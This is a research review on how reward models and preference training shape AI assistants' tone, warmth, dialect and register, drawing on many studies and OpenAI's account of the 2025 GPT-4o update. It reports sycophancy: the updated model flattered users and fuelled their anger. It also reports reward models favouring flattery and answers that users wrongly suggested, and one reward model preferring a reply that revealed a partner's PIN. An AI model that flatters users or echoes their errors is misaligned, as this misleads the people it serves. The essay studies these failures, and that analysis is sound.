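Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and 0.1 is a common value. Suppose the fine-tuned model opened 10% of its factual answers warmly. A lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a warm opening by about 58, which raises that share to 86%, even though raters slightly preferred the plain factual answers. A reward model that took the situation into account would have learned a small penalty for warmth in factual answers, and the share would have fallen to about 1.5%.

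The assistant in this example can still tell the two kinds of conversation apart, but the reward model can't, so training with it teaches the assistant to misjudge when to use each register.

Real reward models do use some information about the situation, so the example exaggerates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how much they rely on five surface features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to produce pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models disagreed with the majority judgment 39.4% of the time.

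Reward models matched human preferences more closely on some features than others. They chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They favoured flattery no more than people did. Three general-purpose models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering reply 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with such models could therefore add a bias that the human raters don't have.

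Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two replies contained jargon, that reply won 54.4% of the time. Although this lead was slight, the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. The link is only a correlation, but further training on pairs in which the jargon-filled reply loses weakens the preference, so the labels can at least shift it.

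The experiment shows that reward models overrate jargon on average, but it used single questions with no information about who was asking. A technical answer about exercise and blood pressure may suit a doctor but confuse a patient. To show that reward models also favor jargon in the wrong places, a tester would have to present the same question as coming from different readers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models and found that correcting a bias can reverse it. An old model favoured long answers to arithmetic problems. The developers of several newer models chose training data to remove that preference but, in this report's terms, moved the threshold too far, so these models penalised length and more often scored a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy.

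All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. This penalty should make assistants blunter, so it can't explain why GPT-4o hedged its praise of an excellent presentation. The reward models also favoured wrong answers that the user had suggested in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could answer correctly.

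### A preference for mainstream English

Dialect is distinct from register, but it offers another way to check whether a reward model adjusts to the user. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used a program to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from mainstream English. After the conversion, all 17 models picked the better reply less often, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model preferred a refusal. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the replies were converted too, it preferred the reply that gave a PIN.

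Mire and colleagues also tested how reward models score replies to prompts written in African American Language. All 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher than the same replies in African American Language, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) between 0.34 and 0.85. Training an assistant with any of these models would reward it for answering in mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American Language.

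The converted texts may exaggerate the bias. Reviewers rated the naturalness of the program's spelling changes at only about three out of five, so the reward models may have been penalising odd writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine of the 17 reward models favoured African American Language, six favoured mainstream English and two had no clear preference. But those texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. It is also unclear whether users want an assistant to match their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language preferred a chatbot that used standard English.

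*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models and found that their dialect preferences changed direction with the task. The same answer scored slightly higher after a question in standard English when the task was about algorithms, but slightly higher after one in African American Language when it was about planning. Yang varied the dialect of the question, whereas Mire and colleagues varied that of the reply, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Training compares replies to the same question, so a bonus that depends only on the question largely cancels out, while one that depends on the reply does not.

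Yang also found a disparity before any preference training. Nine base models gave each token of a question in African American Language about 43% less probability, on average, than each token of the same question in standard English. So reward models can't be the only source of the preference, though Yang trained no models and can't say when it arises. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that a standard English continuation was more predictable to six finished models, even after a passage in African American English. The models varied when choosing between two continuations. Phi-4 picked the standard one 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 matched the passage's dialect 63.4% of the time.

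### GPT-4o and its successors

These studies control the texts being scored, so they are good evidence of which texts a reward model scores highly. None of them compared the writing of two assistants, one trained with a biased reward model and one without. The closest large-scale equivalent is how commercial assistants have changed after an update, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the companies that make them.

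On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Both accounts fit the mechanism described above, since a user who rates a reply is judging that reply alone, not the effect of a month of similar ones.

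OpenAI missed the problem in its checks before release. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the training. If that feedback favours flattery, a flattering model will do well in the trial too.

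Undoing the update restored the earlier, more balanced version, which is fairly good evidence that the update caused the change. The withdrawal doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that each change may have played a part, and gave no results for a version trained without the new signal. Its claim about user feedback is plausible, and the company had access to the data, but the claim isn't a controlled finding. Before the withdrawal was complete, OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions, which it said was meant to reduce much of the harm. If that worked, the model could still write less flatteringly, which would suggest a calibration gap, but the company published no measurements.

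When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users made the opposite complaint, that it was cold. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and announced it was making GPT-5 warmer. By early 2026, users were complaining instead that GPT-5.2 Instant offered consolation they hadn't asked for, which the March update was meant to reduce.

This looks like a threshold moving back and forth, as it did with the reward models that came to penalise length. But GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 differ in many ways besides warmth, and nobody outside the company can tell which training signals caused the changes in tone. The people who found GPT-5 cold may also be different from those who found its successor cloying. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. If the complaints come from different people, letting each user set the level of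 warmth might satisfy most of them. But no fixed level will work for someone who finds an assistant cold after a bereavement and cloying when asking for a boiling point. For that person, the model has to get better at telling the two situations apart.

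## Which training signals improve the choice of register?

The later training that makes an assistant too warm or too stiff can also improve its understanding of why people choose their wording. Yu, Zeng and colleagues measured this in 22 open models in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025). They tested six models after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which accounts for 18 of the 22, and the other four were base models.

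### Explaining a reply at each stage

Each test item contains a short scene, an opening remark and two replies with much the same meaning. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could admit to slacking off lately or answer, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and say when a speaker might prefer it to the other.

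GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 of 1,298 items that all three approved. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' explanations against the references from 1 to 10. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models trained with DPO generally scored 8 or more.

GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of the same model. The table shows how often it preferred the later stage.

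| Model | SFT over base | DPO over SFT | DPO over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Fine-tuning made OLMo-2-32B's explanations slightly worse, but DPO more than made up for it. Pretraining matters too. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, while the much larger OLMo-2-7B, trained on 4 trillion, scored 6.13.

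For each winning explanation, GPT-4.1 also selected the main reason it was better. At every stage, the most common reason was that the explanation identified the speaker's goal. After DPO, more explanations won because they took account of roles, relationships and the social setting, which Yu and colleagues count as sociopragmatic competence. In one example, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the brother says he'll do it right now. OLMo-2-7B's explanation after fine-tuning was that this reply offers quick help. Its explanation after DPO also included that the reply makes the brother seem reliable and considerate.

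The explanation after DPO is also longer, so it has more room for social detail, and GPT-4.1 may be biased toward fuller answers. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, but people may have the same bias.

A bigger limitation is that the model sees both replies and only has to explain one, without having to think of a playful answer or decide whether to give it. Sieker and Zarrieß found a gap between judging and writing, so DPO could make a model better at explaining a joke but less likely to make one. These results are therefore compatible with the evidence that tuning narrows how models write.

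### Four pairs of replies

Whether preference training improves the choice of register depends on what the comparisons contain. For example, raters might compare a plain reply that only answers the question with a warm reply that opens with "I'm so sorry" and then answers it.

| Message | Winner if raters always reward warmth | Winner in paired data |
|---|---|---|
| "I've failed again and can't face my parents. When is the next resit?" | Warm | Warm |
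| "I'm finishing the exam timetable. When is the next resit?" | Warm | Plain |
| "The vet gives our dog a week. How often does he need these tablets?" | Warm | Warm |
| "I'm labelling stock at the surgery. How often do dogs need these tablets?" | Warm | Plain |

If the warm reply is always preferred, a reward model can predict all four verdicts by giving every warm reply a bonus, without using the message. In the paired data, a bonus for either warm or plain replies predicts only two verdicts correctly. A reward model can do better only by using what it can infer about the person from the message.

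The reserved model from the earlier example consoles 40% of the people who need it and 10% of those who don't. Suppose that rewarding warmth everywhere multiplies its odds of opening warmly by nine. With a β of 0.1, this requires warm openings to score only 0.22 points higher, the difference a reward model would learn if raters preferred warmth 55% of the time. Paired data of similar strength would multiply the odds by nine where consolation fits and divide them by nine where it doesn't.

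| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .40 | .10 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Warmth rewarded everywhere | .86 | .50 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Paired data | .86 | .01 | 3.3 | +0.6 |

Rewarding warmth everywhere lowers the model's threshold for using a warm register (its criterion) but barely changes its ability to distinguish situations that call for warmth from those that don't (its sensitivity). Paired data improves sensitivity, though the last row assumes that the reward model always classifies the situation correctly.

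A reward model trained on only four messages might not learn which situations call for a plain reply. Both messages that call for one begin with "I'm" and a verb ending in "-ing", and the model could learn that pattern instead. It would then favor a plain reply when a user writes, "I'm planning my mother's funeral. What time does the crematorium open?" Developers therefore need to train on many varied pairs and test on situations unlike those in training. Half of the four messages call for warmth, which may be a much larger share than in real use, so the criterion might still need adjusting after training.

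Other remedies should also differ in what they change:

| Remedy | What it should mainly change | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Sensitivity if they show when a register fits, production if they only show how it sounds | Higher d′ in situations unlike the examples, or better ratings for a register the user has named |
| Training on reasoning about implied meaning | Sensitivity | Higher d′ in the model's own replies |
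| Preference pairs that reverse with the situation | Sensitivity | Fewer needless uses and no fall in needed ones, in new situations |
| A reward model given the context or a rubric | Sensitivity, if the assistant can work out the context for itself | The same result when the assistant sees only the user's message |
| Feedback on whole conversations | The criterion for habits that irritate through repetition | Fewer stock phrases late in a conversation, with d′ unchanged |
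| General written guidance on tone | The criterion, and sensitivity if the guidance includes contrasting cases | H and F moving together, or moving apart |

### Reward models that see the situation

For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a large set of pairs that reverse in this way. They point out that people comparing two replies often agree only about 65% of the time, partly because the request doesn't say who is asking or why. One of their requests is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs one about nutrition and history, while a student preparing for a business competition needs one about sales.

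GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 such items. A reward model can do no better than chance on them without the scenario. On requests not used in training, a 7-billion-parameter reward model given the scenario chose correctly 74.9% of the time before training on these items and 96.2% afterwards. People agreed with the answers in 95% of a sample of 100 items.

The improvement partly carried over to a dataset that other researchers had built, where the context was a standing instruction to the assistant. Accuracy there rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. But when the context asked for deliberately bad answers, the reward model still, in 51.8% of comparisons from a public chatbot site, picked the reply that people normally prefer. A model that followed the context would almost never have done so.

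Pitis and colleagues also show why a good reward model may not be enough. Let Δ be how much better one reply is than the other, Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of this, c the real context, and ĉ the context the reward model infers. Then:

error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

A model can choose the wrong register because it misjudges what suits the context or because it infers the wrong context. Training on prompts that describe the scenario reduces the first kind of error. The second remains when a user just asks for the boiling point of water, which doesn't state the context.

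Most of these pairs also differ in content more than in tone, and the researchers didn't use the reward model to train an assistant. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) did use a reward model to train one, for customs in 19 cultures. They started with 1,629 written norms and had models turn them into scenes that imply the norm without stating it. Other models answered questions about the scenes, an automatic evaluator that was given the norm scored the answers, and the researchers turned the scores into preference pairs. The evaluator's rubric shaped the labels, but the reward model received only the culture, scene, question and answer.

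In one scene, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift, which by custom should be opened in front of them. General reward models preferred advice to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private, which sounds just as polite but breaks the custom. The *CRISP* reward model correctly preferred the advice to open it in front of them.

The researchers then trained three assistants with this reward model and, for comparison, with a general one. All three improved with *CRISP* on the researchers' own test, but this is weak evidence because the evaluator that scored the test also supplied the training labels. The next table gives scores on CultureForest, a separate test by some of the same authors. The last column shows scores when training also rewarded reasoning that identifies the relevant norm.

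| Assistant | Before | General reward model | *CRISP* | *CRISP* plus norm reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 24.0 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 29.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.9 | 31.9 | 51.8 | 53.7 |

The weakest assistant gained a lot on this second test, and the others gained little or nothing. Training with the general reward model lowered scores sharply, but probably not by erasing knowledge, since all three assistants did better on a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge afterward. Answers in the wrong format may explain part of the drop, as Yuan and colleagues report for the small decline in Qwen3-8B's last score.

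Each of their scenes is built around a norm that applies, which limits how well they measure sensitivity. An assistant that assumed a local custom applied in every scene might do well on them. Pairs of scenes in which the custom applies in only one would expose that habit. Training with *CRISP* alone lowered the quality of answers in scenes where the original assistant had clearly identified the norm, which is a possible sign of trouble. Some of that fall may be chance, since answers that start out unusually good tend to look worse on a second try.

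People's reactions online could supply contrasts more easily. *KARMA* (2026) trains reward models on votes for about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. One version receives information from Reddit about the setting, and the other receives only something like an ordinary chat. If the same joke does well in one community and badly in another, only the first version could learn why. The extra information might also encourage shortcuts, such as favouring whatever is popular in a given community, which is a reason to compare the two versions.

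### Reasoning about what people mean

An assistant that has to infer the situation from a short message might benefit from practice in working out what people mean. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, of one to two billion parameters, to interpret indirect answers as yes or no. For example, replying "Can birds fly?" to "Can you make a cake?" means yes. They trained some versions on the correct label alone and others on the label and a written explanation of it.

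Explanations helped most with supervised fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly given answers, rose from 82.2 out of 100 with labels alone to 93.3 with explanations. But with DPO, explanations lowered its score from 88.5 to 84.2. The content of the explanations also mattered, since fine-tuning on wrong ones made the results much worse.

Sravanthi and colleagues also report that, on kinds of task the models hadn't trained on, models fine-tuned on explanations scored an average of 16.1 points higher than those fine-tuned on labels alone. But fine-tuning on labels alone sometimes lowered scores, so this gap can be larger than the improvement over the untrained model. In a task about what an expression refers to, Gemma scored 15.8 before training, 4.3 after fine-tuning on labels and 69.3 after fine-tuning on explanations. On figurative language, the version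 trained on explanations scored 62.3, only about three points above the untrained model.

The method worked less well when other researchers tried it on larger models. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, whose score improved on a test closely related to the training data but fell from 73.4% to 69.8% on a broader one.

One training method has a model write its own practice problems and compare what a speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. For example, when a colleague answers a question about going to the gym with a rhetorical question, this suggests a joke, because a simple "yes" would have been enough to confirm it. The model then learns to reason this way without being told to, first by imitating its best reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B gained 5.5 points on average across three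 tests of implied meaning.

Park and colleagues also used the test by Yu and colleagues, where Qwen3-14B's score rose from 7.78 to 8.14. A version trained the same way but without the comparisons reached 8.07, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training. On another test, with the comparisons, overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22, but unsupported inferences did not become less common.

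That last result matters for the assistant that consoles someone who asks about boiling water, because that assistant also sees something in the message that isn't there. Interpreting messages more accurately should help a model infer the context, but neither study examined whether the models then replied more suitably. Explanation had a similar limit for House's learners of English, who still responded poorly to other people's requests.

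### Instructions in the prompt

A developer can also ask for better judgement without any training. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with style preferences that an assistant had stored for a user, such as humour, emojis, bold type or a nickname. The assistant wrote formal messages, such as to a tax official or a bank. Three people had agreed on which preferences suited each message. Bold type might suit a letter about a tax discrepancy, but jokes would not.

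The researchers then added an instruction to use the preferences that suited the task and leave out the others. The arrows show the change, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Suitable preferences used | Unsuitable preferences used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% → 85% | 86% → 13% | 0.1 → 2.2 | −1.2 → +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% → 85% | 61% → 41% | 0.9 → 1.3 | −0.7 → −0.4 |
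| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 85% | 53% → 14% | 1.1 → 2.1 | −0.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% → 87% | 41% → 22% | 1.4 → 1.9 | −0.5 → −0.2 |

All four models became more selective, and their thresholds also shifted. A shift in threshold alone could explain Gemini's result only if the evidence varied about 12 times as much among suitable preferences as among unsuitable ones, which is hard to believe. The instruction contained no facts about tax officials, so it more likely prompted the models to use a judgement they could already make.

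Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found direct evidence that a model can recognise unsuitable preferences yet still follow them when writing. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label the preferences in the same formal messages. But the messages it wrote scored 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those unsuitable preferences.

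The researchers then had models label each preference before writing, and measured how strongly they leaned towards using it:

s = ln P(apply) − ln P(suppress)

Just telling the model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised the score s for both suitable and unsuitable preferences, but the scores separated the two about as well as before. Jang and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant b, estimated from other examples, and applied a preference only if s − b was above zero. This reduced unsuitable uses while largely keeping the suitable ones. Because the correction changes only the threshold for applying a preference, it works only as well as the scores already separate suitable from unsuitable uses. A different mix of tasks may need a different b.

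Instructions help less when the situation is subtler. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) varies the circumstances while keeping the user's preference and request the same. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. In one version the user has enough credit for hand-poured coffee, and in the other only enough for coffee from the urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right ready-made reply for both versions, but when it wrote its own reply to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later.

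GPT-6 Astra wrote suitable answers to both versions in 17.9% of the scored pairs, and a stricter instruction raised this to 26.8%. Even with that instruction, it used the preference in both answers 54% of the time, down from 71%. When models chose among ready-made replies, the same instruction reduced unsuitable choices, but it also made seven of the eight models less likely to choose replies that used the preference where it fitted. These preferences concern what to recommend, so the results may not apply exactly to tone. The results do show that recent models can pick a suitable reply but fail to write one.

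Worked examples helped models with taarof and with recognising authorship. Samples of a register usually did little to help models write in it, perhaps because they showed how the register sounds but not when to use it.

### Company guidance and longer feedback

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave, including that they should adapt their tone to the setting. Such guidance can include reasons that a preference between two replies leaves out. Guidance that mainly prescribes more or less warmth will tend to move the criterion. To improve sensitivity, it would have to help a model recognise when warmth is appropriate, for example by contrasting a bereaved user with one who is checking a date.

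The experiment by Yoon and colleagues shows that written guidance in the prompt can change what a model writes. The norm reward in *CRISP* is closer to training on guidance, and it raised the scores of all three assistants slightly further on the researchers' own test. But that reward depended on the particular norm each scene called for, and a general document can't supply the particular norm for every conversation.

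No public experiment seems to have isolated the effect of either company's guidance on tone. Comparing models from before and after a new edition can't isolate it, because the company will have changed other things too. A developer would need to train two copies of the same model, one with the passages on tone and one without, and compare their H and F in situations the document doesn't mention.

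Feedback on whole conversations could catch stock phrases that become irritating only when a model repeats them. But a single low score doesn't show which reply caused it.

Raters could mark the reply where the tone went wrong and explain why it didn't suit the situation. The advisers Bardovi-Harlig and Hartford recorded almost never gave their students this kind of feedback.

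## By whose norms is a machine's register appropriate?

To mark where a reply's tone went wrong, a rater needs some idea of the right tone. Among people, the right tone depends partly on who is speaking, as Dewaele found when he copied his Spanish friends' swearing in Malaga. He knew what Spaniards could say there but wrongly assumed that he could say it too. He first thought this unfair, but later concluded that second-language speakers don't have the same freedom as native speakers. If users also allow machines less freedom than people, a model could copy human speakers perfectly and still sound wrong.

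### What outsiders may say

Dewaele had much the same experience in Britain when he made sarcastic remarks about the public grief over Princess Diana. His listeners told him that a foreigner couldn't understand the matter well enough to joke about it. A Filipino respondent to his questionnaire described being shocked when a foreigner he had just met spoke to him in fluent Tagalog. He replied in English to keep the stranger at a distance.

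Dewaele suggests that native speakers may assume an outsider doesn't grasp the full meaning of the words. That can't explain the Filipino's reaction, since the stranger spoke well. The Filipino felt that the stranger had come "too close to 'home'". Outsiders can adopt other local habits without trouble. For example, a British student in Italy found he had to shout his order to get a coffee. Perhaps people mainly restrict forms that signal closeness or group membership, and shouting for coffee signals neither.

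A language model is an outsider to every human group. If people object to outsiders using their group's slang, users should mind slang from an assistant more than bluntness. This objection should apply only when the assistant speaks for itself. If it drafts a birthday message for someone, the reader will judge the words as the sender's.

### A robot that swears

The closest test of Dewaele's case uses robots. For *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) filmed a robot bumping into a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen. They edited each film into three versions, in which the robot stayed silent, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore. The 76 students who watched the films found the swearing robot the funniest and felt closest to it. It also made them the most uncomfortable, and they liked it less than the mild one.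 These disadvantages came largely from one accident, after which the robot used a curse with a religious meaning. Without the films of that accident, the swearing robot did not score significantly worse than the mild one on discomfort or liking.

Shippy and colleagues also ran an online study with 98 adults and a campus trial with 52 people, and both again found few significant differences between swearing and milder words. This is evidence against a narrower range for machines in general, at least in the United States. But no participants watched a person make the same mistakes and swear, so the studies can't show whether people tolerate swearing more or less from robots than from each other. The humour is also ambiguous, since Dewaele's friends called his swearing "funny" when they meant that he should stop.

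### Borrowing a community's language

Using a community's dialect, unlike swearing at a dropped pen, may imply that the speaker belongs to a group. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered questions about hard-to-notice details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An agent offered help in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants decided whether to use the agent's answer without seeing it, so they had little to go on except the wording of the offer.

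The table shows which agent scored better, with the effect size (Cohen's *d*) where the difference was significant. It covers the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the variety the agent used.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Standard (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trust | Standard (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard (0.20) | No clear difference |
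| Less frustration | Standard (0.21) | Standard (0.25) |
| Sense of a social presence | No clear difference | Slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard (0.44) | No clear difference |

Most of these effects are small, and the comments were divided. One speaker of queer slang wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another complained that the agent used the slang too readily, since even people who use it don't do so constantly. A third thought the slang was out of place in answers to factual questions. Some speakers of African American English found the agent relatable, while others thought it sounded like a joke. One disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

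Only the last of these comments clearly treats the machine as an outsider. Basoah and colleagues give that explanation some weight, arguing that people tie a community's language to membership, which a model can't claim. But GPT-4 wrote the phrases, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the intended variety. A phrase can be recognisable and still sound forced, so the results may partly reflect GPT-4's difficulty writing the dialect naturally. A better test would have speakers of the dialect write the phrases, then tell half the participants that the helper was a person. If participants objected only when they believed the helper was a machine, the outsider explanation would be right.

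The difference between the two groups fits the idea about membership. Basoah and colleagues note that people often learn African American English at home as children, whereas most speakers of queer slang pick it up later, so an outsider might find the slang easier to borrow. Reward models that favour standard English may happen to match what many of these users want from a machine, although users' wishes are not the reason for the bias.

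### Copying a person in the same job

A developer could instead have the assistant write as a person in its role would. People already have expectations of tour guides, bank clerks and tutors, and there are plenty of records of how they talk. *Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach before the current generation of chatbots. Three experienced guides in Flagstaff, Arizona, answered tourists' questions by text message. The researchers then rewrote the answers to match the register of practice dialogues for learners of English, which were closer to face-to-face talk, but kept the information the same.

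After being told that the answers came from a chatbot, 178 people compared the original and rewritten versions of 54 answers. They chose which version was more appropriate, which was more credible and which gave the better experience. They generally preferred the guides' own wording on all three.

The rewriting may have caused some of this preference. A guide had written that hiking at midday was "still lovely" at that time of year. The rewritten version said "It's cool" and added, "I believe you might like to enjoy a midday view." Many readers would reject that as clumsy English, whatever they expect of guides. In an earlier check on a different sample, readers didn't rate the rewritten answers as significantly less natural, but for the main test the researchers picked the answers they had changed most.

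Chaves and colleagues also conclude that register mattered more than individual taste, because their statistical model predicted choices from linguistic features and not from who was choosing. But the model was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the original version. The only individual difference it could detect was whether a person generally preferred one version, so if half the participants liked contractions and half disliked them, it would have missed the disagreement.

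The guides also didn't provide a single standard. On Biber's scale from informational to involved writing, they averaged about 15, 6 and −5, although they were doing the same job in the same place. Some friendly and useful things a guide can say, such as "I took my kids there last week", would also be false from a chatbot. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects more generally to judging models by theories built around human speakers. He draws on work by Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis, who describe AI as a hybrid partner that users know is a machine but still perceive partly through human traits.

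### Matching the user

People who get on well tend to use pronouns, articles and other small words in similar ways, so an assistant that wrote like its user might seem more considerate. The user is also usually the only reader, which is a good reason to let the user's taste decide. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) tested style matching with 162 people, who each talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. One version was always "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". The other version used a program that analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and gave the model instructions on what style to adopt.

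Participants found the fixed version more satisfying (*d* = 0.35) and more personal. They also rated it higher for adapting to them (4.14 out of 5) than the version that was meant to adapt (3.74). Brandt and Wang suspect that the changes of style made the chatbot seem incoherent, but they didn't test this. On average, the two versions matched users' small words about equally well, although the fixed version matched them less closely as the chat went on. The experiment is therefore better evidence against changing the instructions at every turn than against matching a user's style.

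Matching a user's register is riskier when a model guesses who the user is and then how such people talk. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), a study of middle school pupils working online with AI agents, a pupil noticed that some of the agents said "hey fam", though the pupil hadn't heard anyone use the word for about three years. The pupil guessed that someone had said it once and "the AI assumed everyone says it". A guess based on race or sexuality could be insulting as well as out of date.

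Information about a user's identity can still help a model understand the user. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, cite research in which automatic filters often scored drag queens' posts as toxic for containing words like "bitch" that the writers meant affectionately. A model that knew the community could interpret such a post correctly without calling the writer a bitch in reply. Leibo and colleagues warn, though, that identity data is private and that models using it can learn to discriminate. They recommend starting with less sensitive facts, such as what the app is for.

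Asking users what they want avoids guesswork but can't settle every case. Leibo and colleagues point out that when one person's assistant deals with other people, the group's norms apply, whatever its owner prefers.

### Sounding like a machine

An assistant could also keep a plain manner that nobody would mistake for a person's. This avoids borrowing any community's speech and claiming feelings or experiences the model may not have. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, provide evidence that many users would accept it. They measured how human a reply sounds by having an older model, GPT-2, estimate how likely the reply is after different introductions:

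score = log [P(reply after "he said" or "she said") ÷ P(reply after "it said")]

The measure of how human a text sounds gives "Hello!" a positive score, because it comes from people more often than from things, and gives computer code a negative one. Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from preference datasets and found that users tended to prefer the less human-sounding reply. Readers in a smaller study felt that phrases such as "happy to help" added length without information, and that "I can imagine that feeling" could mislead.

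However, the replies with low scores also tended to be longer and more analytical, so some raters may have chosen the fuller answer. An average over many kinds of request is also weak evidence of how a grieving user wants to be answered. Many users found GPT-5 too cold.

Some people seem to have an idea of how a chatbot talks. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a person secretly wrote the replies of a supposed customer service chatbot. Some of the 179 participants became suspicious because replies were informal, empathetic or contained emojis, which they thought unlike a chatbot. But an expectation about how chatbots usually write is only a statistical norm, and it doesn't show that participants would disapprove if a real chatbot wrote that way.

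Users also disagree about what they want. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some people found a chatbot playful when it challenged them, while others called it "snarky" or "rude", and a smaller group wanted it to be more factual and less human. Even a plain manner suits some users better than others. Basoah and colleagues point out that treating standard English as a machine's normal voice favours the people who already speak it.

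### A convention still forming

These disagreements are less surprising if nobody has yet settled how machines should talk. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. It becomes a norm when a community generally encourages it or disapproves of the alternative. Such norms can be arbitrary and can change quickly, as they did for smoking in public. On this view, whether a chatbot may say "fam" depends on what people come to accept, much like which clothes suit a funeral.

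Under the theory, the norms also depend on the kind of machine. A companion chatbot builds up a history with one person, so the looser norms of friendship apply to it. A tool or service is more like a shop assistant, so the norms for strangers apply. The same teasing could therefore be appropriate from a companion and wrong in a banking app.

One objection is that this makes any manner right as long as enough people accept it. *Societal and technological progress* (2025), which develops the same framework, replies that norms vary between communities, but the ways communities learn, adapt and resolve conflicts can still be studied rigorously. This answers the objection but doesn't determine whose norms apply when millions of people from different communities share an assistant. Leibo and colleagues would let communities and app developers tune their own versions, so that a comedy-writing app,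 for example, could joke more freely. They accept that people may find it hard to leave a community whose norms don't suit them.

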